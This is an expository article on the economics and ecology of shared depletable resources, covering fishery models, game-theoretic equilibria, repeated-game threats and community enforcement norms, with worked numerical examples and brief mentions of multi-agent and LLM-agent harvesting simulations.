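# When agents sharing a depletable resource avoid overusing it

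## What a shared, depletable resource is and why it gets overused

A resource is a common-pool resource if it is hard to keep people from using it and if whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. Fishing grounds, pastures, forests and groundwater basins are the usual examples. A private pond does not qualify, because its owner can keep others out, and a radio broadcast does not qualify either, because one person's listening leaves the signal intact for everyone else. Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, a review of the field, call the first property non-excludability and the second subtractability.

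Each user of a shared, depletable resource keeps whatever it takes, while the loss falls on everyone. A group can therefore end up with less than it could have had, and sometimes with nothing. Economists and ecologists have studied this problem with equations since the mid-twentieth century, and they later began using laboratory games. Computer scientists have added simulations in which learning programs or language models harvest the resource. Some groups exhaust the resource, while others sustain it.

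### Regrowth, overuse and collapse

The stock is the amount of the resource that exists at a given moment, for instance the tonnes of fish in a bay. Without harvesting, a living stock grows until it reaches the carrying capacity, the largest stock the environment can hold. Most models describe this growth with the logistic equation, in which a stock B with carrying capacity K regrows per period by

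rB(1 − B/K).

Here r is the regeneration rate, the proportional rate at which a small stock regrows. The factor in brackets is close to 1 for a small stock and falls to 0 as the stock approaches the carrying capacity. Regrowth is therefore slow when the stock is very small, because a few fish have few offspring, and when it is nearly full, because the bay has little room for more. Regrowth peaks at rK/4, when the stock is at half the carrying capacity. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest per period that regrowth can replace indefinitely.

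With K = 100 and r = 0.4, the maximum sustainable yield is 10 per period, at a stock of 50. Stocks of 90 and 10 both regrow by 3.6 per period. Fishers can therefore land 3.6 per period indefinitely from a nearly full bay or a nearly empty one, but this takes 4% of the fish each period in the full bay and 36% in the empty one.

Fishing the nearly empty bay is overuse, which means harvesting so much that the group is worse off over time than it would be with a feasible lower harvest. Overuse need not end in collapse, which is a fall of the stock to zero or below the level from which it can recover. If the fishers keep catching 36% of the stock, a stock that slips below 10 regrows faster than they remove it and climbs back to 10. The low stock is stable because the catch shrinks along with it. If the fishers instead caught 3.6 every period, however few fish remained, any stock below 10 would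 fall to zero.

Biologists call overuse a "component" tragedy when users run the resource down and a "collapsing" tragedy when they destroy it. Bairagya, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Eco-evolutionary games for harvesting self-renewing common resource*, work out which to expect when users can harvest at either a low or a high rate. If the resource regrows more slowly than even the low rate removes it, collapse is certain. If it regrows faster than the high rate removes it, the stock can shrink but cannot vanish. If regrowth falls between these two rates, the case they study in detail, the outcome depends on how many users choose each rate.

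### The Gordon-Schaefer model

The economist H. Scott Gordon and the biologist Milner Schaefer added harvesting to the logistic equation. Their model is still the standard starting point for fisheries economics. The harvest per period is qEB, where E is effort (days at sea, for example) and q, the catchability, is the fraction of the stock that one unit of effort removes. The stock then changes according to

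dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − qEB.

If effort stays constant, the stock settles where regrowth equals harvest, at B = K(1 − qE/r). More effort lowers the stock, which goes to zero once qE reaches r. The sustainable harvest is qEK(1 − qE/r), which rises with effort, peaks and then falls.

Prices and costs pick out two further points on this curve besides the maximum yield. Let p be the price of a unit of harvest and c the cost of a unit of effort. It is convenient to combine them in the ratio b = c/(pqK). At a stock of bK, one unit of effort earns exactly what it costs. With K = 100, r = 0.4, p = 1 and b = 0.2, the model gives these values:

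| | Share of stock taken per period (qE) | Stock | Harvest | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 0.16 | 60 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Maximum yield | 0.20 | 50 | 10 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Open access | 0.32 | 20 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 |

A single owner would limit fishing to the level that maximizes profit. This leaves more fish in the water than maximizing yield would, because fish are cheaper to catch when they are plentiful. Under open access, anyone may join, and newcomers keep arriving until revenue only covers cost. The fishery then earns its users no profit, even though a fifth of the stock survives. The cost of catching the remaining fish protects them, and Li and colleagues note that a negligible cost or a very high price can push effort past the point of collapse.

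### A fixed number of users

Open access is an extreme case. Many fisheries and pastures have a known group of users, each large enough to notice its own effect on the stock. These users face a social dilemma, in which each does better by taking more, whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone holds back than if everyone takes more.

Two users of the example resource are enough to show this, assuming now that harvesting is free (b = 0). If each takes 10% of the stock per period, the stock stays at 50 and each harvests 5. If one raises its share to 13.3%, the stock falls to 41.7, and that user harvests 5.6 while the other harvests 4.2. If both take 13.3%, the stock falls to 33.3 and each harvests 4.4. Each user harvests more by taking 13.3%, whether the other takes 10% (5.6 against 5) or 13.3% (4.4 against 4.2). So both take 13.3%, and each ends up with 4.4 instead of 5. Game theorists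 call this pattern of payoffs the prisoner's dilemma. A user who limits its harvest to a level the resource could bear if everyone did the same is a cooperator, and one who harvests more than that is a defector.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no user gains by changing its own strategy alone. To find it for N users, write h for one user's harvest rate (its own qE) and H for the sum of all N rates. The stock settles at K(1 − H/r), so this user lands hK(1 − H/r) per period. Raising h slightly has two effects on its catch. It gains K(1 − H/r) per unit of extra h, because it takes a larger share of the stock, and it loses hK/r, because the stock shrinks. At the user's best choice the two are equal, which gives h = r − H. When all N users choose alike, H = Nh, and therefore

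h = r/(N + 1), with a stock of K/(N + 1).

The joint harvest is rKN/(N + 1)². The best possible harvest is rK/4, at a stock of K/2, so the group obtains the fraction 4N/(N + 1)² of what it could have. For the example resource the formulas give:

| Users | Stock | Joint harvest | Harvest per user | Per user at the joint optimum | Share of best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
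| 2 | 33.3 | 8.9 | 4.4 | 5 | 89% |
| 5 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 2 | 56% |
| 10 | 9.1 | 3.3 | 0.33 | 1 | 33% |
| 20 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 18% |

In the five-user case, each user takes 4% of the stock per period at the joint optimum and lands 2. If the other four stay at 4%, the fifth does best by tripling its rate to 12%. The stock then drops from 50 to 30, the fifth user's catch rises to 3.6, and each of the others' catches falls to 1.2. The fifth user gains 1.6, while the other four lose a total of 3.2. Li and colleagues generalize that each of N users bears only 1/N of the damage it does, so it has less reason to hold back as N grows.

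When effort is costly, users deplete the stock less, but they still lose the same share of the maximum joint profit. *Two-player game*, Lindroos's lecture notes on fisheries, derives an equilibrium stock of K(1 + Nb)/(N + 1) for N users with costly effort. With b = 0.2, five users leave 33.3% of K, compared with 16.7% when effort is costless. As N grows, the stock falls toward bK, the open-access level. Joint profit is still 4N/(N + 1)² of the maximum for any b below 1.

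Other models of selfish harvesting lead to similar results. Gros (2022), in *Generic catastrophic poverty when selfish investors exploit a degradable common resource*, assumes that returns fall exponentially as total investment rises. Total exploitation stays finite however many investors join, but with N investors the typical payoff shrinks as 1/N², whereas cooperating investors would each get a share of order 1/N. The harvest per user in the table falls in the same way. Gros also finds an exception when investors are not identical, because a few with much lower costs than the rest can keep large payoffs as N grows. *Spatial ecology, optimal control and game theoretical fishing problems* (2022) models fish and boats spread over space and shows that there is an equilibrium in which the total harvest goes to zero as the number of players increases.

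The formula K/(N + 1) leaves out a worse Nash equilibrium, in which the users destroy the stock. If harvesting is free and the other users together already take enough to destroy the stock, no single user can save it by holding back, so none gains by doing so. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) finds both types of equilibrium in a model with several "greedy" populations, whose leaders each set their population's extraction rate, and one population whose incentives favour restraint when the resource is scarce. The model has infinitely many equilibria in which the resource is gone and a single symmetric one in which it survives. The level at which it survives falls as greedy populations are added but does not always reach zero.

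The calculation also assumes that each user chooses one level of effort and keeps to it. Overuse can be worse when users can adjust their effort continuously. Diekert (2012), in *The Tragedy of the Commons from a Game-Theoretic Perspective*, describes a dynamic fishery in which two identical users are enough to push the stock down to the level where neither makes a profit.

### Patience and imitation

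The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff one period later counts to a user today. At 0.9, a catch of 10 next period is worth 9 now. A low discount factor can lead to depletion even without rivals. Li and colleagues point out that a sole owner may rationally liquidate a stock that grows more slowly than money invested elsewhere. For the example resource with free harvesting, that happens once the discount factor drops to about 0.67. The discount factor also affects whether threats of retaliation can keep a group restrained. Hannesson found in *Fishing as a Supergame* that when fish are highly mobile, such threats can work only for fairly small numbers of users.

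Many users do not calculate at all. They copy whoever seems to be doing well, or, in the case of microbes and plants, the more successful type leaves more descendants. Replicator dynamics are equations for this process, in which a strategy spreads when it earns more than the population average. With two strategies, the share x of cooperators changes according to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(payoff of cooperators − payoff of defectors).

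The product x(1 − x) makes change slow when nearly everyone already behaves alike. If defectors always get higher payoffs, cooperators die out from any starting share short of 100%. But payoffs may depend on the stock, which users' behaviour raises or lowers. In this feedback game, restraint can bring the higher payoff in some states of the resource and not in others.

### Two meanings of "more users"

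Some studies of group size add users but keep the resource the same size, while others enlarge the resource in proportion to the number of users.

Adding users to a resource increases total demand. In *Coevolution of Resource and Strategies in Common-Pool Resource Dilemmas* (2024), N users share one logistic resource and each removes a fixed fraction of it per period. The regeneration rate is higher than the total harvest rate of N cooperators but lower than that of N defectors. *Impact of resource availability and conformity effect on sustainability of common-pool resources* (2023) rewrites the same set-up so that only the ratio of total harvest rate to regeneration rate matters. Doubling the number of users then has the same effect on the balance between harvest and regrowth as halving the speed of regrowth. A harvest rate that is restrained when there are few users can therefore wipe out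 the stock when there are more. In the example resource, five users who take 4% each hold the stock at its most productive level, but ten users who take 4% each remove 40% per period, which equals r, and the stock dies out.

Suppose instead that the bay doubles in size along with the fleet, so that each boat covers the same area as before but half the fraction of the bay. Ten boats working as hard as the five did now take 2% each from a bay that can hold 200. The stock settles at 100, and each boat lands 2, as before. Demand per fish is unchanged, but each boat now bears a tenth of the damage it does instead of a fifth, and this alone lowers the equilibrium. When all follow their own interest, each of the ten lands 0.66, compared with 1.1 in the group of five. That is 33% of the best possible harvest, the same percentage that ten users obtain from the original bay.

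Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, enlarged the resource in this way in a simulated fishery with 2 to 64 agents, each learning by trial and error to increase its own catch. They calculated the critical size that the unharvested stock must exceed for the fishery to survive when everyone fishes at full effort, which was about 0.79 units per agent at the growth rate they used. Just above that size, the fishery cannot collapse, but full effort keeps the stock, and therefore the catch, low. Below it, the agents have to learn restraint, and larger groups found this harder even though the stock per agent was the same. Groups of 8 learned restraint at 0.4 times the critical size, while groups of 64 still failed at 0.8 times, although both had a shared periodic signal they could use to learn to take turns. Dilution is probably not the whole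 explanation, because Danassis and colleagues stress that learning itself becomes harder when many others are changing their behaviour at the same time.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also scales the resource with the group. Each of n players takes either 1/(2n) or 1/n of the stock per round, so the group removes half the stock if everyone takes the smaller share and all of it if everyone takes the larger, whether n is 4 or 256. Extra demand therefore cannot explain poor results in the larger groups.

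### From Hardin's claim to testable conditions

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He described herdsmen who each add animals to an open pasture because each keeps the gain from his own animals while everyone shares the harm from overgrazing. He concluded that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." Diekert argues that the story doesn't prove this, because universal overgrazing is not a Nash equilibrium under payoffs like Hardin's. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gathered evidence that many communities have kept shared resources productive for generations under their own rules, with users monitoring one another and punishing overuse. In Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin later limited his claim to an "unmanaged commons".

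Four conditions could explain why some shared resources survive and others are ruined. The payoffs for restraint and overuse determine how tempting it is to take more, and in the static model the cost of effort alone determines how much stock remains when there are many users. The speed of regrowth is decisive when harvest rates are fixed, but it drops out of K/(N + 1) because users who can choose their effort harvest a fast-growing resource harder. The number of users matters through total demand, dilution, or both. The starting state makes no difference in the Gordon-Schaefer model as long as effort is constant and some stock remains. Under bistability, however, there are two stable outcomes, and the initial stock or the initial share of cooperators determines which one the group reaches.

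## Users who plan ahead: the fish war model

In the Gordon-Schaefer calculation, each user picked one level of effort and kept to it. Fishing nations can look at the stock every season and decide again, knowing that the fish they leave will breed and that their rivals will catch some of the offspring. Levhari and Mirman, prompted by the international disputes over fishing rights of their time, introduced the standard model of this situation in *The Great Fish War* (1980). Their model has two countries, and a later paper, *Fish Wars*, extends it to n users.

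### How much each user leaves in the water

Let x be the stock at the start of a period, as a fraction of the carrying capacity. The users harvest and leave an amount s, which grows by the start of the next period to

s^α, with α between 0 and 1.

If α is 0.5, a remaining stock of 0.25 grows to 0.5, and a full stock of 1 stays at 1. The closer α is to 1, the slower the regrowth. A catch of c gives a user a payoff of log c, so increasing a catch by 1% adds the same payoff whether the catch is small or large. Each user maximizes the sum of its payoffs over time, discounted by a factor of β per period.

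A sole owner who considers leaving 1% more fish can expect a stock α% larger next period, α²% larger in the period after, and so on. If the owner always takes the same share of the stock, its catches grow by the same percentages. With discounting, these gains are worth αβ + (αβ)² + … = αβ/(1 − αβ) percent of one period's catch. The cost is a cut of s/C percent in today's catch C. At the best choice the two are equal:

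s/C = αβ/(1 − αβ).

The owner therefore leaves the share αβ of the stock and catches the rest. The size of the stock drops out of the equation, so the same share is best whether fish are scarce or plentiful.

When n users each optimize alone, a larger stock raises each user's future catches by the same percentages as before. But a user who wants to leave 1% more fish has to pay for all of it out of its own catch c, while the benefit goes to everyone. Its best choice is s/c = αβ/(1 − αβ), with its own catch in place of the total. Since n equal catches and the remaining fish add up to the stock, the share left is

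αβ/(n − (n − 1)αβ).

For α = 0.5 and β = 0.95, αβ is 0.475. The table gives the long-run results, with stocks and catches as percentages of the carrying capacity.

| Users | Share of stock left each period | Long-run stock | Joint catch | Catch per user | Per user under joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| 2 | 31.1% | 31.1 | 21.4 | 10.7 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 15.3% | 15.3 | 13.0 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
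| 10 | 8.3% | 8.3 | 7.6 | 0.76 | 2.5 |

These losses are close to those in the static model, and greater patience hardly reduces them. As β approaches 1, the share left when α = 0.5 approaches 1/(n + 1), the same as in the static model. Ten users who value the distant future as much as the present would still keep the stock at only 9% of capacity, because each gets only a tenth of next year's catch.

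### The long-run stock

If the users leave a share λ of the stock every period, the stock settles at λ^(α/(1 − α)), whatever its starting size. For α = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so the stock settles at λ itself, which is why two columns of the table agree. A higher α means slower regrowth and makes the differences between joint planners and selfish users much larger. With α = 0.8, the stock settles at 33% of capacity under joint planners, 14% under two selfish users and 0.3% under ten.

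The stock never reaches zero in this model, however many users there are. One reason is that a user who catches nothing has a payoff of minus infinity, so nobody takes the last fish. The more important reason is the growth rule, which makes a smaller stock multiply faster. When α = 0.5, a stock at one ten-thousandth of capacity grows a hundredfold in one period. Real fish can multiply only so fast, so the absence of collapse in the model results from its mathematics and is little evidence that real fisheries would avoid it.

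Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, show that the outcome depends heavily on this rule. They instead let the stock multiply by a fixed factor each period. The formulas for the share left still hold, with α set to 1. With β = 0.95, joint planners sustain any stock that grows by more than 5.3% per period. Two selfish users sustain the stock only if it grows by more than 10.5%, and by the same formula ten users need growth above 53%. Below those rates the stock dwindles towards zero.

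Amir and Nannerup also trace the overuse to how users respond to the stock. If one country leaves an extra tonne of fish, the other finds a larger stock next year and takes its usual share. If both countries instead commit at the outset to a fixed catch for every future year, the rival's catch no longer rises with the stock. The country that saved the fish then gets the whole return, and selfish planning leads to the joint optimum. Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could collect such plans and hold users to them. No user would gain by being the only one to depart from its plan, whereas a user under an ordinary quota often would. The result depends on predictable regrowth, and it fails if one user's sales lower the price the others get.

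### Threats

Users in the fish war respond only to the current stock. If they also remember past catches, each can make its own restraint depend on everyone else's. Under a grim trigger strategy, a user holds back as long as all the others have done so, but harvests selfishly forever after a single breach.

In a game that repeats with the same payoffs every round, let R be the payoff when all hold back, T the payoff from overusing while the others hold back, and P the payoff when all overuse. Holding back is worth R/(1 − β) in total. A breach brings T once and P from then on, or T + βP/(1 − β). As Li and colleagues set out, the threat therefore works if

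β ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The two-user example in the previous section had catches of R = 5, T = 5.6 and P = 4.4. If these were the payoffs in every round, a discount factor of 0.5 would be enough.

The folk theorem generalizes this result. If players are patient enough, any feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself even if the others tried to minimize its payoff can be an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game. The theorem shows that restraint is possible but does not predict it, because overuse by everyone is also an equilibrium.

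With a living stock, the payoffs change after a breach. Suppose two users with α = 0.5 and β = 0.95 have kept the stock at 47.5 and catch 12.5 each. If one cheats, its best catch is 18.4. The stock then regrows to 40.8, both users switch to selfish harvesting, and the cheater's next catches are 14.0, 12.3 and 11.5, falling toward 10.7. The cheater still catches more than 12.5 in the first period after the breach, because the fish that both had saved take time to run down. Its catch drops below 12.5 only in the second period, so the threat of selfish harvesting deters only users who look that far ahead.

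Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, worked out when the threat is strong enough in the fish war. In Amir and Nannerup's notation, with β for the discount factor, two users can sustain the full joint optimum if

β log(2 − αβ) − β(1 − α) log 2 − (1 − β) log(1 + αβ) ≥ 0.

For α = 0.5 this requires a β of about 0.55, and for other values of α the threshold lies between 0.5 and about 0.61. The condition does not depend on the starting stock. Less patient users can still sustain partial restraint, with catches between the joint optimum and the selfish level.

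The threat is credible because selfish harvesting is itself an equilibrium. But Cave points out that after a breach, all the users would be better off if they agreed to forget it, and the threat deters a user less if that user expects to be forgiven. Cave therefore asks which agreements would survive such renegotiation, and concludes that threats can still improve on the selfish outcome, but that repeated or severe breaches limit how much cooperation is possible.

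### How many users a threat can restrain

Repeating Cave's calculation for ten users raises the threshold only from 0.55 to 0.62, and for an unlimited number it approaches 1/(1 + α), or two thirds when α = 0.5. Group size would then hardly matter to anyone moderately patient. Hannesson reached a much less hopeful result with a model in which users maximize profit, the stock grows logistically and fish become costlier to catch as they become scarce. The others discover a breach after one period and then fish the stock down every year until a further catch would earn nothing. The threat works only if the number of users is below

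β/(1 − β) × (π₀ − π₁)/g,

where π₀ is the group's profit per period under restraint, π₁ its profit after the breakdown, and g the cheater's one-off gain.

Suppose the regeneration rate is 0.2, the carrying capacity is 100, the price is 1, β is 0.95, and costs make fishing unprofitable below a stock of 10. The group does best to leave 44 in the water each year, which earns it 3.9 a year. After a breakdown it earns 0.1 a year. A cheater immediately gains 19.4, because the fish left in the water amount to nine years' catch. The limit on the number of users is 19 × (3.9 − 0.1)/19.4, or about 3.7, so the threat can restrain three users but not four. It can restrain two users if β is 0.9 and fifteen if β is 0.99.

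Different payoffs explain most of the gap between the two models. A user with logarithmic payoffs gains little from one enormous catch followed by lean years, so it cheats only moderately and has a strong reason to avoid the lean years that follow. A profit-maximizing fleet can take the enormous catch and save the money. Hannesson's assumption of profit maximization seems better for commercial fishing, while logarithmic payoffs may suit people who eat what they catch.

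Hannesson also found that raising the regeneration rate from 0.2 to 0.5 roughly doubled the number of users a threat could restrain, because a breakdown then destroys more future growth. Raising the lowest cost of catching fish from 10% to 90% of the price also doubled the number, since a cheater gains less when fishing is costly. Differences between users reduced the number. A user who can fish more cheaply than the others does comparatively well after a breakdown, and a modest cost advantage cut the possible group to little more than two.

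The threat works much better when fish move slowly. If each country fishes its own waters and the fish mix only between seasons, a cheater can strip its own area but not its neighbours'. In the example above with β = 0.9, restraint then becomes possible for any number of countries. But it is possible for at most seven countries if β is 0.85, and at most eleven if β stays at 0.9 but fishing costs halve. Outsiders who can't be threatened also do a lot of damage. If a country controls 95% of a stock and the other 5% is open to anyone on the high seas, the country does best to leave only three quarters as many fish as it would if it controlled the whole stock, and total profit falls by a third.

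A harsher punishment could restrain more users if the punishers would be willing to carry it out. Polasky, Tarui and colleagues (2006), in *Cooperation in the commons*, look for the worst outcome that users could credibly impose on a cheater when costs depend on the stock. This threat sustains full cooperation over the widest range of discount rates, growth rates, prices and numbers of users, though that range still has limits.

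### Starting stocks and expectations

In the original fish war, the starting stock affects only how long the users take to reach the long-run level. In other models it can determine whether they preserve the resource at all. *Joint Exploitation of a Productive Asset* (Jess Benhabib and Roy Radner, 1992) starts from the expectation that users who cannot bind themselves will overuse a shared asset. It analyses efficient equilibria based on triggers, as well as a "switching equilibrium". In Hannesson's model, restraint is harder to begin when the stock is below its best level, because users have to stop fishing altogether until it recovers, and restraint earns them nothing for some years.

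Sorger (1996), in *Markov-Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, found that the starting stock matters even when users respond only to the current stock. The model has n users who harvest continuously, each with a maximum harvest rate. If the resource is productive enough, there are infinitely many equilibria in which users catch more as the stock rises and all fish at full capacity above the efficient level. A user therefore gains little by saving extra fish, and taking extra lowers everyone's later catches, including the user's own. If the stock starts at the efficient level or higher, some of these equilibria keep it arbitrarily close to that level for an arbitrarily long time. The stock eventually declines, but to a level above zero. In the published version (1998), Sorger adds that the users' payoffs can also come arbitrarily close to the best possible.

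But fishing at full capacity until nothing remains can also be an equilibrium, as in the static model. Sorger shows that this happens if there are enough users, they are impatient enough, or their boats can catch enough. Both kinds of equilibrium can exist for the same resource. Suppose three users share a logistic stock with a regeneration rate of 1 per year, each can harvest up to half the carrying capacity per year, payoffs equal the square root of the catch, and the discount factor is about 0.9. These values satisfy Sorger's conditions for both equilibria. If the stock starts at the efficient level, 45% of carrying capacity, the three users can keep it close to that level for decades or destroy it in about four months. The two cases differ only in what the users expect of one another.

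So selfish users who plan ahead may preserve a stock, even a large one. Joosten (2011) notes that credible strategies can sustain fully efficient use in a two-user fish war when the users are patient enough to care only about their average catch over an unlimited future. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, give an example in which users without memory harvest too little, though they prove that these users' payoffs always fall short of the best possible. Akao and Sorger (2012), in *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, cite a model by Dockner and Nishimura in which rivals preserve a stock that joint owners would choose to liquidate.

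Akao and Sorger prove that almost any path of the stock, sustainable or ruinous, is an equilibrium of some game of this type. They choose the users' preferences to fit the path and let those preferences depend on the stock itself. The discount factor must be below a limit that depends on the path, and it may have to be very low for the preferences to look conventional. The theorem therefore rules out a general law that commons end in ruin, but it does not imply that a given fishery could end up either sustained or ruined.

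In *Harvesting the Commons*, Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger find a tipping point that depends on the number of users relative to the cost of harvesting. The more productive the ecosystem, the more users it takes to reach that point. A sharp drop in productivity, a surge in population or a fall in harvesting costs can push an unmanaged resource past it into ruin.

### Hidden catches and bad years

Threats deter cheating only if users find out about it, and they are weaker when users find out late. In Hannesson's model with slow-moving fish, cheating is profitable for some group sizes only because the other countries don't notice until the season has ended. If they noticed and retaliated within the same season, cheating would never be profitable, however many countries took part. In laboratory experiments with people, Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, likewise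 found that information about other participants' actions affected how much people cooperated.

Hidden catches are less of an obstacle than they seem if regrowth is predictable. In the fish war, anyone who sees this year's stock can calculate exactly how many fish the group left last year. A shortfall proves that somebody cheated, and users do not need to know who, because the grim trigger punishes everyone alike. Tarui, Mason and colleagues (2008) show in *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* that users who cannot observe one another's harvests can still cooperate under suitable conditions. In their strategy, users punish a breach harshly and then forgive it, which they find consistent with behaviour in experiments and in real communities.

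When regrowth is random, a low stock no longer proves that someone cheated. When one of the two users in the earlier example cheated, the stock came back at 40.8 instead of 47.5, a shortfall of 14%. A cold spring that cut regrowth by 14% would look the same to users who could see only the stock. Li and colleagues warn that under the grim trigger, one such misreading ends cooperation permanently. If each year has a 5% chance of being this bad, restraint lasts 20 years on average and has only a 36% chance of surviving the first 20, even if nobody ever cheats. The users could wait for a larger shortfall before retaliating, but then each could take a little extra every year and attribute the shortfall to the weather.

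Temporary punishment lets users recover from a mistake. Hannesson shows that a finite punishment can deter the same number of users as a permanent one if it lasts long enough. In the example with β = 0.95, his formula gives a minimum of 16 years for two users and 34 for three. Users would spend some of that time waiting for the fish to regrow, since a stock fished down to 10 needs about ten years without fishing to reach 44. A false alarm would therefore leave two honest users with almost no profit for about 16 years, and a shorter punishment would no longer deter cheating.

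## Communities that punish overuse

In the fish war, users punish a breach by going back to harvesting selfishly, which is in each user's interest once restraint has broken down. Many real communities punish in ways that leave the punisher worse off. Lobster fishers in Maine, for example, warn intruders and then destroy their gear, which is illegal and risky. A purely selfish fisher would leave this to others, because the overuse has already happened and punishing it brings no gain. If everyone reasons this way, nobody punishes and the threat deters nobody. In *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use*, Sethi and Somanathan (1996) asked whether such punishment can survive if users copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating ahead.

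### Cooperators, defectors and enforcers

Their model has three types of user. Cooperators and enforcers harvest with a low effort L, and defectors harvest with a high effort H. Each enforcer also punishes every defector, which costs the defector d and the enforcer c. Let m be the net return on a unit of effort, meaning the value of the catch minus the cost of the labour. It falls as total effort rises. The payoffs are:

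| Type | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperator | Lm |
| Defector | Hm − d × (number of enforcers) |
| Enforcer | Lm − c × (number of defectors) |

The shares of the three types change according to replicator dynamics. A population without defectors can keep them out if the punishment outweighs the extra catch:

d × (number of enforcers) > (H − L)m.

Sethi and Somanathan give a numerical example with ten users, d = 0.8, c = 0.1 and a fixed stock. Each user earns 1.24 if all choose the jointly best effort, and 0.32 if all choose the selfish equilibrium effort. When almost everyone holds back, defecting adds 1.56 to a user's payoff. Two enforcers together inflict a loss of 1.6 on each defector, just enough to outweigh this gain. The model treats shares as continuous, so the minimum share of enforcers needed is 19.5% of the population.

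Universal defection is also stable, whatever the values of c and d. A lone enforcer among nine defectors would lose payoff by punishing all nine and would reduce each defector's payoff by only 0.8. The model therefore has two stable outcomes, and the initial mix of types determines which one the community reaches.

Suppose half of the ten users start as defectors. If the other half is split equally between enforcers and cooperators, the defectors die out, and enforcers end up as a little over a third of the population. If only 20% start as enforcers and 30% as cooperators, the defectors' share first falls from 50% to about 25%, then climbs to 100%. In both cases, punishment makes defecting unprofitable at the start. But punishing lowers the enforcers' own payoffs and not the cooperators', so enforcers lose ground to cooperators as long as any defectors remain. In the second case, the enforcers'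 share drops to about 14% while a quarter of the users are still defecting, and from then on there are too few enforcers to keep defecting unprofitable.

### How enforcement breaks down

Once the defectors are gone, enforcers have nobody to punish and earn exactly as much as cooperators, so nothing favours enforcers or keeps their share steady. If a few defectors appear from time to time, through newcomers or experimentation, enforcers give up some earnings to drive them out, and their share falls slightly relative to cooperators each time. The community looks equally restrained throughout, but it becomes less able to resist defectors. Once the enforcers' share falls below 19.5%, the next defectors prosper.

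Restraint can survive this erosion if new enforcers also appear. In a version of Sethi and Somanathan's model, a small fraction of users is continually replaced by newcomers, who are split equally among cooperators, enforcers and defectors. With a replacement rate of 5%, restraint survives in a population of 56% cooperators, 43% enforcers and 1% defectors. It does not survive if all the newcomers are defectors. So the norm needs some source of new enforcers besides imitation of the users who earn the most, such as upbringing.

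A higher price for the harvest makes defecting more tempting. Suppose the price rises in the ten-user example, and users adjust the low effort level to the new joint optimum and the high one to the new selfish equilibrium. A 20% rise doubles the required share of enforcers to 40%, and a 50% rise brings it to 83%. Once the rise reaches about 60%, a user does better by defecting even if everyone else is an enforcer, so the restrained outcome is no longer stable. Better harvesting technology has the same effect if it raises the catch per unit of effort by the same percentage. Higher wages elsewhere have the opposite effect, because users give up more income for each extra hour of harvesting.

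A community with 36% enforcers would not visibly change its behaviour after a small price rise, but a 20% rise would end its restraint. Restraint would not return if the price later fell back, because universal defection is also stable at the old price. Sethi and Somanathan see this persistence as an advantage of their model over the folk theorem, under which communities could also alternate between restraint and overuse, because they argue that both cooperation and its absence tend to last in the field.

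Each enforcer punishes every defector, so if the share of enforcers stays the same, a larger group punishes each defector more. But Sethi and Somanathan expect anonymity to weaken social penalties in large groups, and population growth to raise the price of the resource and lower wages. They conclude that population growth will probably make restraint harder to sustain.

The full model also lets the stock change. Restrained users always maintain a larger stock than defectors would, so the stock falls when the norm breaks down. If harvesting is still worthwhile when the stock is too small to recover, defectors may destroy a resource that restrained users could have kept indefinitely. If harvesting stops being worthwhile before the stock falls that low, some of it survives.

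Enforcement cannot save a resource that regrows too slowly to sustain even restrained use. Faster regrowth supports a larger stock, but a larger stock raises the catch per unit of effort, which makes users more tempted to overuse it.

### Shutting defectors out

Communities can also punish by withholding help. In the model of Tavoni, Schlüter and Levin (2011), in *The survival of the conformist*, farmers draw irrigation water from a common reservoir, and those who keep to the agreed amount refuse to lend machinery or transport to those who exceed it. The model has no separate enforcers. If π_C and π_D are the incomes of cooperators and defectors from farming, a defector ends up with

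π_D − ω(π_D − π_C)/π_D,

where ω measures the strength of ostracism. It follows that cooperators spread whenever ω is greater than π_D. Ostracism requires a critical mass: with the main parameter values, ω is close to zero when fewer than 30% of farmers cooperate, reaches about a third of its maximum at 50%, and is near its maximum at 80%.

The table shows the results for these values, assuming the water level has adjusted to the farmers' behaviour. The last two columns give the stock as a percentage of the reservoir's capacity.

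| Defector's water use, relative to a cooperator's | Cooperators needed at the start | Long-run share of cooperators above that threshold | Stock above the threshold | Stock below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 57% | 100% | 42% | 31% |
| 2.5 times | 62% | 82% | 36% | 20% |
| 3.8 times (selfish equilibrium) | 60% | 69% | 26% | 13% |

The starting share needed is similar in all three rows, but how complete the restraint becomes depends on how much defectors take. Defectors who take less than about twice a cooperator's share disappear entirely. Some of those who take more remain, because they earn enough from a well-filled reservoir to make up for being outcasts. The reservoir never runs dry, even if everyone defects, because rain and snowmelt refill it at a rate that doesn't depend on how much water is left.

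Less water makes restraint easier to sustain in this model. Suppose defectors use 2.5 times as much as cooperators and everyone's effort stays constant. If the inflow is below about half its standard value, full restraint is stable, and a community needs to start with only about 52% cooperators to reach it. If the inflow is between half the standard value and about a fifth above the standard value, a community that starts with enough cooperators ends up with a mix of cooperators and defectors. With still more water, everyone ends up defecting, whatever the starting share. Tavoni and colleagues show that an irregular inflow also favours cooperators, because fluctuations lower the average water level and so reduce defectors' income.

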